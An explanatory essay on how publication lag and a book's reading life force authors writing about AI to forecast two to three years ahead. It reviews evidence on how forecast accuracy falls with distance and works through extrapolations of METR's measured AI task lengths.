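# How Far Ahead a Book on AI Should Look: Lead Time and Accuracy in Forecasts of Two to Three Years

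## Why a book about AI has to forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. Josh Bernoff, an editor and co-author of business books, wrote that Amazon had more than 20,000 books with "artificial intelligence" in the title or subtitle, in a blog post called *Don't write a book on artificial intelligence. You'll regret it*. His objection was mostly about speed. A book usually takes a year or more to get from its author to shops, people keep reading it for some time after that, and AI changes a good deal during that time.

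An author cannot simply describe AI as it is, because the description dates from the month of writing and readers take it to be current in the month they read it. An author who leaves out the future is still forecasting that nothing important will change in between.

Most of the change happens in AI models. An AI model is a computer program that developers produce by training it on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is a product, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times. Frontier laboratories are the few companies that build the most capable models at a given time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

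A rising benchmark score does not by itself make a book on AI obsolete. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, a follower of Christopher Penn's series *You Ask, I Answer* asked what he would change in his handbook on AI for marketers. Penn did not mind being out of date by a few percentage points of performance, so long as the technology still did the same thing. But new functions had dated his third edition within about a year, as software began making pictures from written prompts and language models became able to complete whole documents.

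### Horizon, lag, lead time and reading life

Four spans of time decide how far ahead an author has to look.

The *projection horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. An author who writes in July 2027 about January 2030 has a projection horizon of 30 months.

The *publication lag* is the time between writing a passage and publishing it. If a passage written in July 2027 comes out in July 2028, the lag is 12 months.

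The *lead time*, or the warning the reader gets, is the projection horizon minus the publication lag. In this example it is 18 months for somebody who buys the book on the day it comes out. If the horizon is shorter than the lag, the lead time is negative. The forecast date has then passed before the book reaches the shops, and the reader can only check whether the forecast was right.

The *reading life* is the years after publication during which people still read the book as current. Few readers buy a book on its first day, so to write something that holds when they open it, the author has to look ahead by the publication lag plus the months between publication and reading. For a reader in the middle of the book's life, that distance is the lag plus half the reading life.

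### One book's calendar

In an earlier post, *How to write books about fast-changing technology*, Bernoff wrote that traditional publishers typically take 15 to 18 months from signing a deal to publishing the book, and that a strategy book about technological change has a shelf life of about three years.

If an author and a publisher sign a contract in January 2027, the book appears between April and July 2028, and people read it as current until the spring or summer of 2031. At Penguin Random House, production starts about a year before the on-sale date, according to the publisher's guide *How PRH Turns Your Manuscript into a Printed Book* (Bethea, 2023). The author and editor should have mostly finished with the manuscript by nine months before that date, according to the publisher's *Updated Author Portal Resource* (2021). The table uses the later publication date, July 2028.

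| Date | What happens | What the author can know and still use | Months to the middle of the reading life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | Author and publisher sign | AI as of the end of 2026 | 36 |
| July 2027 | Production starts | The first half of 2027 | 30 |
| October 2027 | Author and editor have mostly finished the manuscript | Events up to early autumn 2027 | 27 |
| January to March 2028 | Advance copies go to reviewers | News that fits into a small correction or a late afterword | 24 to 22 |
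| July 2028 | Book goes on sale | Nothing more, short of a new edition | 18 |
| January 2030 | Middle of the reading life | | 0 |
| July 2031 | End of the reading life | | |

The author writes the book between January and October 2027, and the typical reader reads it in January 2030, 27 to 36 months later. On the 15-month schedule, the manuscript is mostly done by July 2027 and the middle of the book's reading life is October 2029, so the gap between the finished text and the reader is again 27 months.

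In the months after October 2027, the author can see what is happening in AI but can do little to update the book. According to Bethea, copy editors, designers and typesetters work on the text in turn, and by the time the author sees the first typeset pages, only final touches are possible. The printer ships finished copies to the warehouse six weeks before release. An ebook doesn't help much, since Penguin Random House sends the file to retailers only one or two weeks before publication day.

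Bernoff's 15 to 18 months look a little short, at least for a big publisher. In the commentary to its *Model Trade Book Contract*, the Authors Guild, the American writers' association, reports that standard agreements give the publisher 12 to 18 months to bring a book out, with 18 "far more typical". Publishers often beat that deadline, but the period starts only when they accept the complete manuscript, so the time the author spends writing comes on top. At One Signal, a small imprint of Simon & Schuster, authors typically take one to two years to complete a manuscript after the deal, and the book then needs about nine months to reach retailers, according to Author Learning Center's *The Process and Timeline of Publishing with One Signal*. That makes 21 to 33 months from signature. University presses are no quicker in production, which takes nine months to a year according to Ask UP's *How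 long does the production process take?*

The time from deal to publication varies a lot, but the time from finished text to publication is mostly nine to twelve months. Adding half of a three-year reading life gives a forecast horizon of 27 to 30 months. If the publisher takes the full 18 months the contract allows, the horizon is three years.

The three-year reading life is much less certain, because it is one practitioner's estimate and Bernoff later shortened it for AI. In a post warning against writing books on AI, he recalled that his book on social media strategy stayed relevant for about five years, with a revision after three, and his book on mobile strategy for about three. He wrote that a similar book on AI would last "a year if you're lucky". Other authors' habits suggest something in between. David Meerman Scott's handbook on marketing, which Bernoff holds up as a model, went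 through nine editions in 17 years, roughly one every two years. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, published the bestseller *Co-Intelligence* in 2024 and scheduled its successor for October 2026. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he explains that the earlier book was not exactly out of date, but was "written about a world of chatbots", before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work without a person steering each step.

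If the pessimistic figure is right and people read the book for only a year, the midpoint of that year comes six months after publication, and the forecast horizon falls to 15 to 18 months. The author still has to forecast further ahead than the gap that embarrassed Penn.

### Books that events overtook before print

Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, wrote *These Strange New Minds* for general readers who wanted to know whether chatbots think. The hardback was due in autumn 2024, according to his agent's notice, *Viking pre-empts These Strange New Minds*, but it was delayed, and Kirkus Reviews' *These Strange New Minds* gives the American publication date as 11 March 2025. In an interview, Metacast's *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (2025), Summerfield asked listeners to think back to the "medieval period of AI" and said the book "was actually finished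 at the end of 2023", more than a year before it came out in America.

Summerfield dealt with the gap by adding an afterword. Reason's *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think* (2026) summarised its main updates: language models reasoned and conversed better than they had two years earlier, they were starting to carry out tasks for users as well as answer them, and criminals could do more with them. These are large additions to the book's account of what the models can do. The central argument held up better. Summerfield had argued against people who deny on principle that a machine could reason, and he told the interviewer that their claim that models reason badly was hard to defend in 2023 and probably harder in 2025. The technology had moved in a direction that favoured his argument, which is about the best an author can hope for from a long lag.

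*Author Purgatory* (2025), a blog post by a less prominent author, describes the wait for a book on AI to come out. Written a week before the release, it lists what had happened in the preceding months: more powerful models, a new video app from OpenAI, and web browsers with built-in AI from nearly all the leading vendors. The author was half pleased and half anxious that what the book described was already coming true, and "faster than anyone could have predicted".

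Sometimes an event dates a book when it is too late to revise it. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic's *I, Human*, a book about AI and what makes people unique, came out on 28 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, and the NZ Herald pointed out that it never mentions ChatGPT. The newspaper was fairly forgiving, because much of the book concerns how algorithms had shaped commerce and politics over the previous 20 years, and that history had not changed. But people who picked up a book on AI in March 2023 would have wanted to read about ChatGPT.

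Some publishers now joke about how quickly AI books go out of date. The blurb for Manning's *The Complete Obsolete Guide to Generative AI* says the book is "probably already out of date".

### How to shorten the lag

In the earlier post, Bernoff recommended leaving traditional publishing. He had seen prolific authors write and publish a book in three months by self-publishing and printing copies to order. Greenleaf Book Group's *How Long Will It Take to Publish My Book?* estimates that self-publishing takes from a week to six months, depending on how finished the manuscript is. Bernoff estimated that a hybrid publisher, which charges the author for professional editing and production, takes four to seven months. Hybrid publishing typically costs at least $20,000, compared with $5,000 for some self-publishing services. He also advised authors to aim for 25,000 to 40,000 words, use one editor,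 skip the hardback and publish a new edition every year. He estimated that an update takes a quarter to a half of the work of the original.

Some books do come out this quickly. On 9 January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Murray (2023) discussed in a *Fortune* newsletter a book on how marketers could use ChatGPT, large parts of which ChatGPT had written. Small presses can be quick as well. In spring 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely announced in his newsletter, Obsolete, that his book of the same name was finished, with copies for early buyers due in May and general release on 23 June. He had worked on it for nearly three years, however, and the lag for each passage starts when its author last revised it. Authors who publish online can eliminate the lag, and some sell an unfinished book and keep revising it, but readers have to come back to see the changes.

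Even with no lag between writing and publication, the midpoint of a three-year reading life comes 18 months after the writing. Frequent new editions help more than a shorter lag because they shorten the reading life of each edition. With a three-month lag and yearly editions, the midpoint comes only nine months after the writing, but the author never stops writing the book.

Bernoff also advised writing about strategy and leaving out product features. This is sensible, because planning, governance, hiring and training change more slowly than software, but a book about strategy still has to forecast. A chapter on whom to hire depends on what AI will be unable to do when the new employees start work.

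Bernoff is harder on books that forecast openly. In the later post he called AI a chaotic system and compared predicting it to predicting the weather on a given date a year ahead. He thought predictions about AI would probably diverge from reality within six months and so look laughable after an 18-month publishing cycle. He offers no tally of predictions to support the six months, and his comparison also leaves room for some forecasts. In January, people in the northern hemisphere can't tell whether it will rain on 14 July, but they can tell that July will be warmer. Predicting which company will lead in 2030, or what its product will be called, is like predicting rain on a given day. Predicting whether models will handle longer tasks than they do now may be closer to predicting the season, and one can measure how far that holds.

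### Terms for judging a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, for example a 70% chance that some model passes a given benchmark before 2029. A single forecast like this is hard to judge right or wrong, so researchers look at many together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur.

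The Brier score measures forecast error as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of change. People often express steady percentage growth as a doubling time. Suppose some measure of AI has been doubling every six months when the author finishes the manuscript in October 2027. If that rate continued, the measure would double four and a half times in the 27 months to January 2030, and someone reading the book then would find it about 23 times higher. If the doubling time turned out to be nine months, it would double three times and be eight times higher.

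## How accuracy falls as a forecast reaches further

To measure how accuracy changes with distance, a researcher needs many forecasts whose dates have passed. She groups them by how far ahead they looked, compares each one with what happened, and averages the errors in each group. Comparing the average errors at one, two and three years shows how much accuracy falls with each extra year.

The Brier score measures the error of a forecast about an event that either happens or doesn't. For a quantity such as a price, the error is the gap between the forecast and the real figure. If the quantity tends to change by some percentage each year, researchers usually measure the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios. A forecast of twice the real figure is then as wrong as a forecast of half of it. If somebody forecasts eightfold growth and the quantity grows 23-fold, the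 forecast is off by about one and a half doublings.

### Where a forecast stops being useful

Every forecasting method has a limit to how far ahead its forecasts are useful. In *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) set out formal ways to find this limit for models of forests, soils and animal populations.

One way to measure a forecast's useful range is to set a tolerance, the largest error the user can accept, and find the first date at which the forecast's error exceeds it. The range therefore depends on the user. A weather forecast that is out by 2°C is good enough for most people but can be useless to a farmer with a crop at risk, so the same forecast has a shorter useful range for the farmer than for a tourist.

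The alternative is to compare the forecast with a baseline, a simple rule that takes no skill. Common baselines are "no change", which uses today's value as the forecast for every later date, and the long-term average. Wesselkamp and colleagues use a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the baseline's error. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no more accurate than the baseline scores 0. The useful range ends where the score falls to 0.

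A forecast can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Borders rarely move from one year to the next, so an expert on borders can be right almost every time and still do no better than someone who always predicts "no change". A forecast about a fast-moving technology can be off by a factor of two and still be much better than assuming that nothing will change. An author writing about AI therefore has to worry less about beating the baseline than about how much error a passage can tolerate, which depends on what it claims. "Models will handle longer tasks" can remain true despite an error that would make a specific number of hours wrong.

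### Extrapolating the cost of a technology

Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation for technology in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk and more than 30 industrial chemicals. They chose a past year, forecast costs in later years using only the costs known by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year and forecast distance gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

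Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by taking the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the last m years and assuming it would continue. They mostly used m = 5, which requires six years of data.

To work out how large the errors ought to be, they modelled the cost of each technology as a steady trend plus random shocks:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the trend, and n is a random shock that differs from year to year and has a typical size K. The shocks accumulate. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than the trend implied, next year's fall starts from the higher price, and the price does not tend to return to the old trend line.

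Under this model, the mean squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from shocks that arrive after the forecast. Some raise the cost and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and three years of shocks produce three times the squared error of one year, not nine times. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. With only m past changes to average, the forecaster gets μ slightly wrong, so the forecast drifts from the true path by the same amount every year. After τ years the miss is τ times as large, and its square is τ² times as large. More past data gives a better estimate of the trend, so this term is divided by m.

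A constant, (m − 1)/(m − 3), multiplies the whole expression because the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks from the same few years. It is the same at every distance, so it cancels when comparing one distance with another. The table gives the results for m = 5. The last column is the square root of the sum, divided by the square root of the one-year figure.

| Years ahead (τ) | From shocks (τ) | From misjudging the trend (τ²/5) | Sum | Typical error, as a multiple of the one-year error |
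| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 |

The error in a two-year forecast is typically about 1.5 times that in a one-year forecast, and the error in a three-year forecast is about twice as large. For an author who finishes a manuscript 27 to 30 months before the typical reader opens the book, the error is between 1.6 and 1.8 times that of a one-year forecast. The added error matters, but accuracy doesn't drop sharply at any point.

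At two or three years, most of the error comes from unpredictable shocks. A forecaster who knew the true trend exactly would have a three-year error only about a fifth smaller than one who estimated it from five past changes. Beyond five years, misjudging the trend accounts for more of the error than the shocks do, and a longer record helps much more. Farmer and Lafond found that errors fell roughly as the formula predicts when they lengthened the window of past data from four years to 16, so for these technologies the older data was still worth using.

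How much a doubled error matters depends on how fast the technology improves. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. For those figures, the formula gives a typical three-year error of a factor of 1.4, which is as big as the change from the trend itself, a drop of only about a quarter over the same three years. Transistor costs had larger shocks, about 24% on the same logarithmic scale, and a typical three-year error of a factor of 1.7, but the trend cut the cost to less than a quarter in that time. Faster-improving technologies generally had larger shocks in the data, but for transistors the trend was much larger than the shocks.

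In the same model, whether a trend forecast beats a "no change" forecast does not depend on how far ahead it reaches. Future shocks add K²τ to the expected squared error of both. The no-change forecast also misses the whole trend, which adds μ²τ², while the trend forecast adds K²τ²/m instead. Both additions grow with τ², so extrapolation beats "no change" whenever the yearly trend is larger than K/√m. For solar panels with m = 5, that threshold is 6.7% a year, and the trend was 10%. By this test the model sets no limit on the useful range of a trend forecast, so the limit depends only on how much error the user will tolerate.

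The squared errors in the data were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because it treats each year's shock as independent, while good years tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond got a close match by letting 63% of each year's surprise carry over into the next year's change. With that value, their extended formula makes the two-year error about 1.8 times the one-year error and the three-year error about 2.5 times. They warn that this formula is only approximate when m is as small as five, and the actual one-year errors were somewhat larger than it predicted, which would lower the three-year multiple, so a reasonable guess is between 2 and 2.5. Doubling the squared error also widens the typical three-year miss from a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 for solar panels, and from 1.7 to 2.1 for transistors.

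The results probably also overstate accuracy a little because of how the technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which trends would last, and would have extrapolated some that failed. However, the remaining 53 technologies include several whose trends broke, and the totals count those errors. The forecasts were not significantly optimistic or pessimistic up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to check.

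### Why distant forecasts can seem more accurate

Most forecasts in a book on AI are judgements about whether something will happen, rather than extrapolations of a cost curve. The largest public records of such judgements come from forecasting websites. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, hobbyists give probabilities for almost any event. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has stricter rules for writing and settling questions, and combines its users' answers into a community forecast.

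An extract from PredictionBook covers 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people on 14,033 questions. Sorted by distance, the scores go the wrong way.

| Time until the answer was known | Predictions | Average Brier score | Score the forecasters would have had if perfectly calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
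| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so these people appear to have seen five years ahead more clearly than five months ahead.

The last column explains most of the improvement in scores on distant questions. A calibrated forecaster who says 60% will average a score of 0.24, because the event doesn't happen 40% of the time, while one who says 90% will average 0.09. More extreme probabilities therefore lower the expected score, and people gave more extreme ones on distant questions. The gap between the actual and expected scores hardly changes, from 0.024 under a year to 0.022 beyond five years. The scores improved because it was easier to be confident about the distant questions, not because the forecasting was better.

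People ask different kinds of questions about the near future and the distant future. A question about next month might be who will win a close election. Questions about 2040 might be whether a large country will still exist or whether people will have landed on Mars, and these are easier to guess correctly. If a researcher pools all the questions, this difference can hide the loss of accuracy at longer range or even make accuracy seem to improve. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

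Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem. The blogger niplav did this in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, using a similar download from the two sites. Within a question, forecasts made closer to the answer were more accurate on both sites. When whole questions were compared, those that stayed open longer scored slightly better on PredictionBook, and there was no detectable relationship on Metaculus. Pooled community forecasts on Metaculus also got worse with distance, from an average score of 0.151 in the last year before the answer to about 0.168 further out.

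Accuracy clearly falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Straight lines fitted within questions show the Brier score rising by about 0.003 for each extra day before the answer. Over a year that would add more than 1, the worst possible score, so the lines can only describe the last weeks or months before an answer. Half of the forecasts were made within about four months of the answer. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. For Metaculus, the estimate was 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. For PredictionBook, the estimates were 18 years and less than a day. The results depend too much on the choice of curve for any of them to be a reliable limit on prediction.

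Even on the same question, forecasts can score better as the deadline approaches without the forecaster understanding the subject any better. Many questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, and the time left for it to happen shrinks as that date approaches. A commenter in the forum discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* gives the example of an earthquake that is equally likely on any day. Suppose the chance is 0.2% a day. A year before the deadline, a good forecaster gives a 52% chance of an earthquake. With a month left and no earthquake so far, she gives a 6% chance, and her forecast scores much better on average.

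That discussion also reproduces unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Around 375 days before questions closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance at giving the right answer the higher probability. The "superforecasters", whom the project had chosen for their earlier accuracy, did much better than chance at 375 days, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Since many of the questions had deadlines, some of the improvement near the end was probably the earthquake effect, but the difference between the two groups at the same distance is harder to explain that way.

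Prediction markets, where people bet money on events, show the same pattern over shorter spans. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the Brier scores of both markets and language models improved as events approached, though some models beat the market further out. Delay also distorts market prices. A contract that will almost certainly pay a dollar in a year sells for less than its probability suggests, because the buyer's money is tied up until then. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) reports that raw prices were less reliable the further away the event was, and that correcting for the waiting time removed much of the problem.

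PredictionBook users expected too many things to happen, and the bias was stronger for more distant events. A rough correction fitted to half of the data lowers a 70% forecast to about 64% when the answer is less than a year away, and to about 53% when it is one to three years away. Corrected forecasts were still not well calibrated beyond a year, so the exact figures are unreliable. The bias probably arose because most questions took the form "will X happen?", and when X is a vivid change, people forget how often such changes don't happen. Writers who list events two or three years away are answering the same kind of question and may make the same mistake.

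### Forecasts made decades ahead

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each prediction on a five-point scale. About 45% counted as accurate. The best included the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

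Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than a 45% success rate over 33 years would justify. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they had meant something weaker and decided that they probably hadn't. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would accept bets at odds of up to five to one, or a probability of up to 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred likelier still. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no way to tell how hard the questions were.

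Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were below about 50%. Albright attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing was steadily getting cheaper and more capable. Farmer and Lafond's cost data fits this explanation. The yearly trend for transistors was about twice the size of their yearly shocks, and few other technologies had a ratio close to that.

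Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar split. They had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020, taken from five sources (one a novel) published between 1991 and 2000. The average accuracy was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. AI software belongs to the first group and robots mostly to the second.

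The scoring behind the 0.76 was generous in several ways. A prediction counted as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, was on sale, or was in experimental use, even if no army was using it widely. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, which made the test harsher, but they also threw out predictions too vague to judge. They did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, so a forecast could score well and still leave its readers unprepared. They call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

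Their paper also summarises a 2013 review by Fye and colleagues, which found much lower success rates. Forecasts of when a technology would arrive succeeded 38 to 39% of the time at distances of up to ten years, and 14% of the time beyond that. Most failed even at one to five years. A good part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast distance on either side of the predicted year, so a three-year forecast had to be right to within about 11 months and a 20-year forecast to within six years. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology had arrived by a deadline, so a forecast still succeeded if the technology arrived ten years early. A claim that something will be possible by 2030 is therefore easier to get right than a claim that it will happen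 in 2030.

The best study to ask the same questions over several long periods is also one of the smallest. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other educated forecasters how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers once the 25 years were up. The Brier score worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. Nuclear specialists had an average score of 0.034, better than the other forecasters' 0.057, but border specialists had no advantage.

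The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had little time to think and could give probabilities only in steps of ten points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Some of the growth in error was also unavoidable, since more borders change in 25 years than in five and it is easy to score well by saying that a rare event won't happen. The study does show that error can grow slowly when the subject changes slowly, but Tetlock and colleagues chose their subjects because they change slowly, so it is weak evidence about a field that changes every few months.

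Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that he could learn little from the old ones. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, few studies had a baseline, and often nobody had planned to check the forecasts. He was also unconvinced by the comparison with random guessing in Fye and colleagues' review.

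Muehlhauser found that people had exaggerated how much accuracy falls over the shorter ranges that matter to an author. People often cite Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgement as proof that experts do no better than chance five years out. The study compared forecasts of one or two years with forecasts that mostly covered three to five. Muehlhauser reported that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

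## A worked example: projecting the length of tasks AI can do

Farmer and Lafond could use prices, but AI ability has no price to track. The closest thing to a long record comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates how long a task each leading model can complete, and that length has doubled many times since 2019. The trend is easy to extend, so it shows clearly how much accuracy an author loses with each extra year of lead time. Enough time has also passed to check some of the early extrapolations.

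### How METR measures task length

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. If that average is two hours, it is a two-hour task, however long a model spends on it. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check.

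METR then has a model try each task, usually six times, with tools that let it write and run code over many steps. Models nearly always manage tasks that take a person a few seconds and mostly fail at tasks that take days. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the chance of success at each length, then finds the length where that chance is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, gives this length as 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR calls it a "time horizon", but "task length" is plainer and avoids confusion with the projection horizon.

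A model with a task length of two hours cannot do everything a professional can do in two hours. METR's testers are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a task length of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

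METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is a good deal shorter than the 50% length. In the data up to early 2025 the two lengths grew at almost exactly the same pace, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that models would succeed at a given task 80% of the time about 14 months after they succeeded at it half the time. An author who writes that AI "can do" something should decide which success rate they mean, because 14 months is about half the time between finishing a manuscript and a typical reader reading it.

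### What each extra year costs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that task length had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, since 2019. For models released since 2024 the doubling time was 118 days, though the difference could have been noise. By November 2026 there was less doubt that growth had sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a task length of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

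After 36 months, a seven-month doubling time gives 36/7 = 5.1 doublings, or 35-fold growth. A 3.6-month doubling time gives ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold growth. The last two columns apply each rate to a task length of 27 hours.

| Distance | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Fast forecast divided by slow | 27 hours becomes (slow) | 27 hours becomes (fast) |
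| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 times | 10 times | 3 | 89 hours | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 11 times | 100 times | 9 | 290 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 3 years | 35 times | 1,000 times | 29 | 950 hours | 28,000 hours |

If two authors agree on the length of tasks AI can do now but disagree about the doubling time, their forecasts for one year ahead can differ by a factor of three. One projects tasks of about two working weeks and the other about seven, and a chapter on what to delegate to AI might still suit both forecasts. For three years ahead, one projects tasks that take a person six months and the other tasks that take 14 years, which is too large a difference for any single chapter to suit both.

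The disagreement doubles every 7.4 months, which multiplies it by about three each year. It is already about 12-fold at 27 months, the shorter of the distances worked out earlier for a traditionally published book. On a logarithmic scale it grows in a straight line, from 1.6 doublings after one year to 4.9 after three. This part of forecast error comes from misjudging the trend, and it can easily outweigh all other sources of error when something grows three- to tenfold a year.

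### The right event in the wrong year

Authors write more often about when something will happen than about how large a number will be. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to find when task length would reach a skilled person's working week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). It describes these dates as extrapolation, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products. The table uses the same three lengths and starts from 27 hours in November 2026.

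| Task length | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working week, 40 hours | January 2027 | March 2027 | 2 months |
| Working month, 167 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 | 9 months |
| Working year, 2,000 hours | October 2028 | July 2030 | 21 months |

The same two doubling times produce dates that look much closer together than the task lengths did. The slower trend takes a little under twice as long to reach any given length, so the error in the date grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks, while the error in the length grows exponentially. An author can therefore be right that models will do a month's work but wrong about the year. "By the end of 2028" is right at either rate, but "in 2027" is right only at the faster one.

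The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, ran into the same split in 2025. In its *Beyond The Last Horizon*, both trends reached month-long tasks, but the long-run trend did so in 2030 and the recent, faster one in 2027.

Date errors are also larger in one direction than the other. Suppose an author uses the seven-month doubling time to describe AI three years ahead, and the true figure is 3.6 months. The predicted 35-fold growth then takes only 18 or 19 months. If the book is published nine to twelve months after the text is finished, that growth happens in its first year on sale. If the author uses the faster rate and the slower one is right, the predicted 1,000-fold growth takes nearly six years, and the prediction stays wrong for as long as the book is read.

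### Testing the method from March 2025

In March 2025 the best model had a task length of about one hour. Extending the trend from there to November 2026, 20 months later, would have given about 7 hours with the long-run doubling time of 212 days and about 36 hours with the faster one of 118 days. Kinniment and colleagues' figure was up to 27 hours.

The projection at the faster rate was much closer, a third too high, while the one at the long-run rate was too low by almost a factor of four. The faster projection reached 27 hours about seven weeks early, and the long-run projection would have reached it in December 2027, 13 months late. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months.

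That comparison is inexact because METR changed the tasks in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had become too good for the old tasks, and that the November 2026 set adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The 27-hour figure applies to the new tasks with checkable answers. If a 20-hour task in the new set is harder for models than a 20-hour task in the old one, 27 hours understates the progress since March 2025.

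There is weak evidence for this. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a task length of about five hours on the old tasks. A year of doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that to about 50 hours, but METR reported 27. This is most likely because models score shorter lengths on the new tasks, although chance variation in one model's score could explain part of the gap. If models do score shorter lengths on the new tasks, even the faster extrapolation may have been a little slow.

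An earlier change of tasks, in January 2026, affected individual scores less. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had scored before, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. The estimated growth rate was more sensitive to the change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

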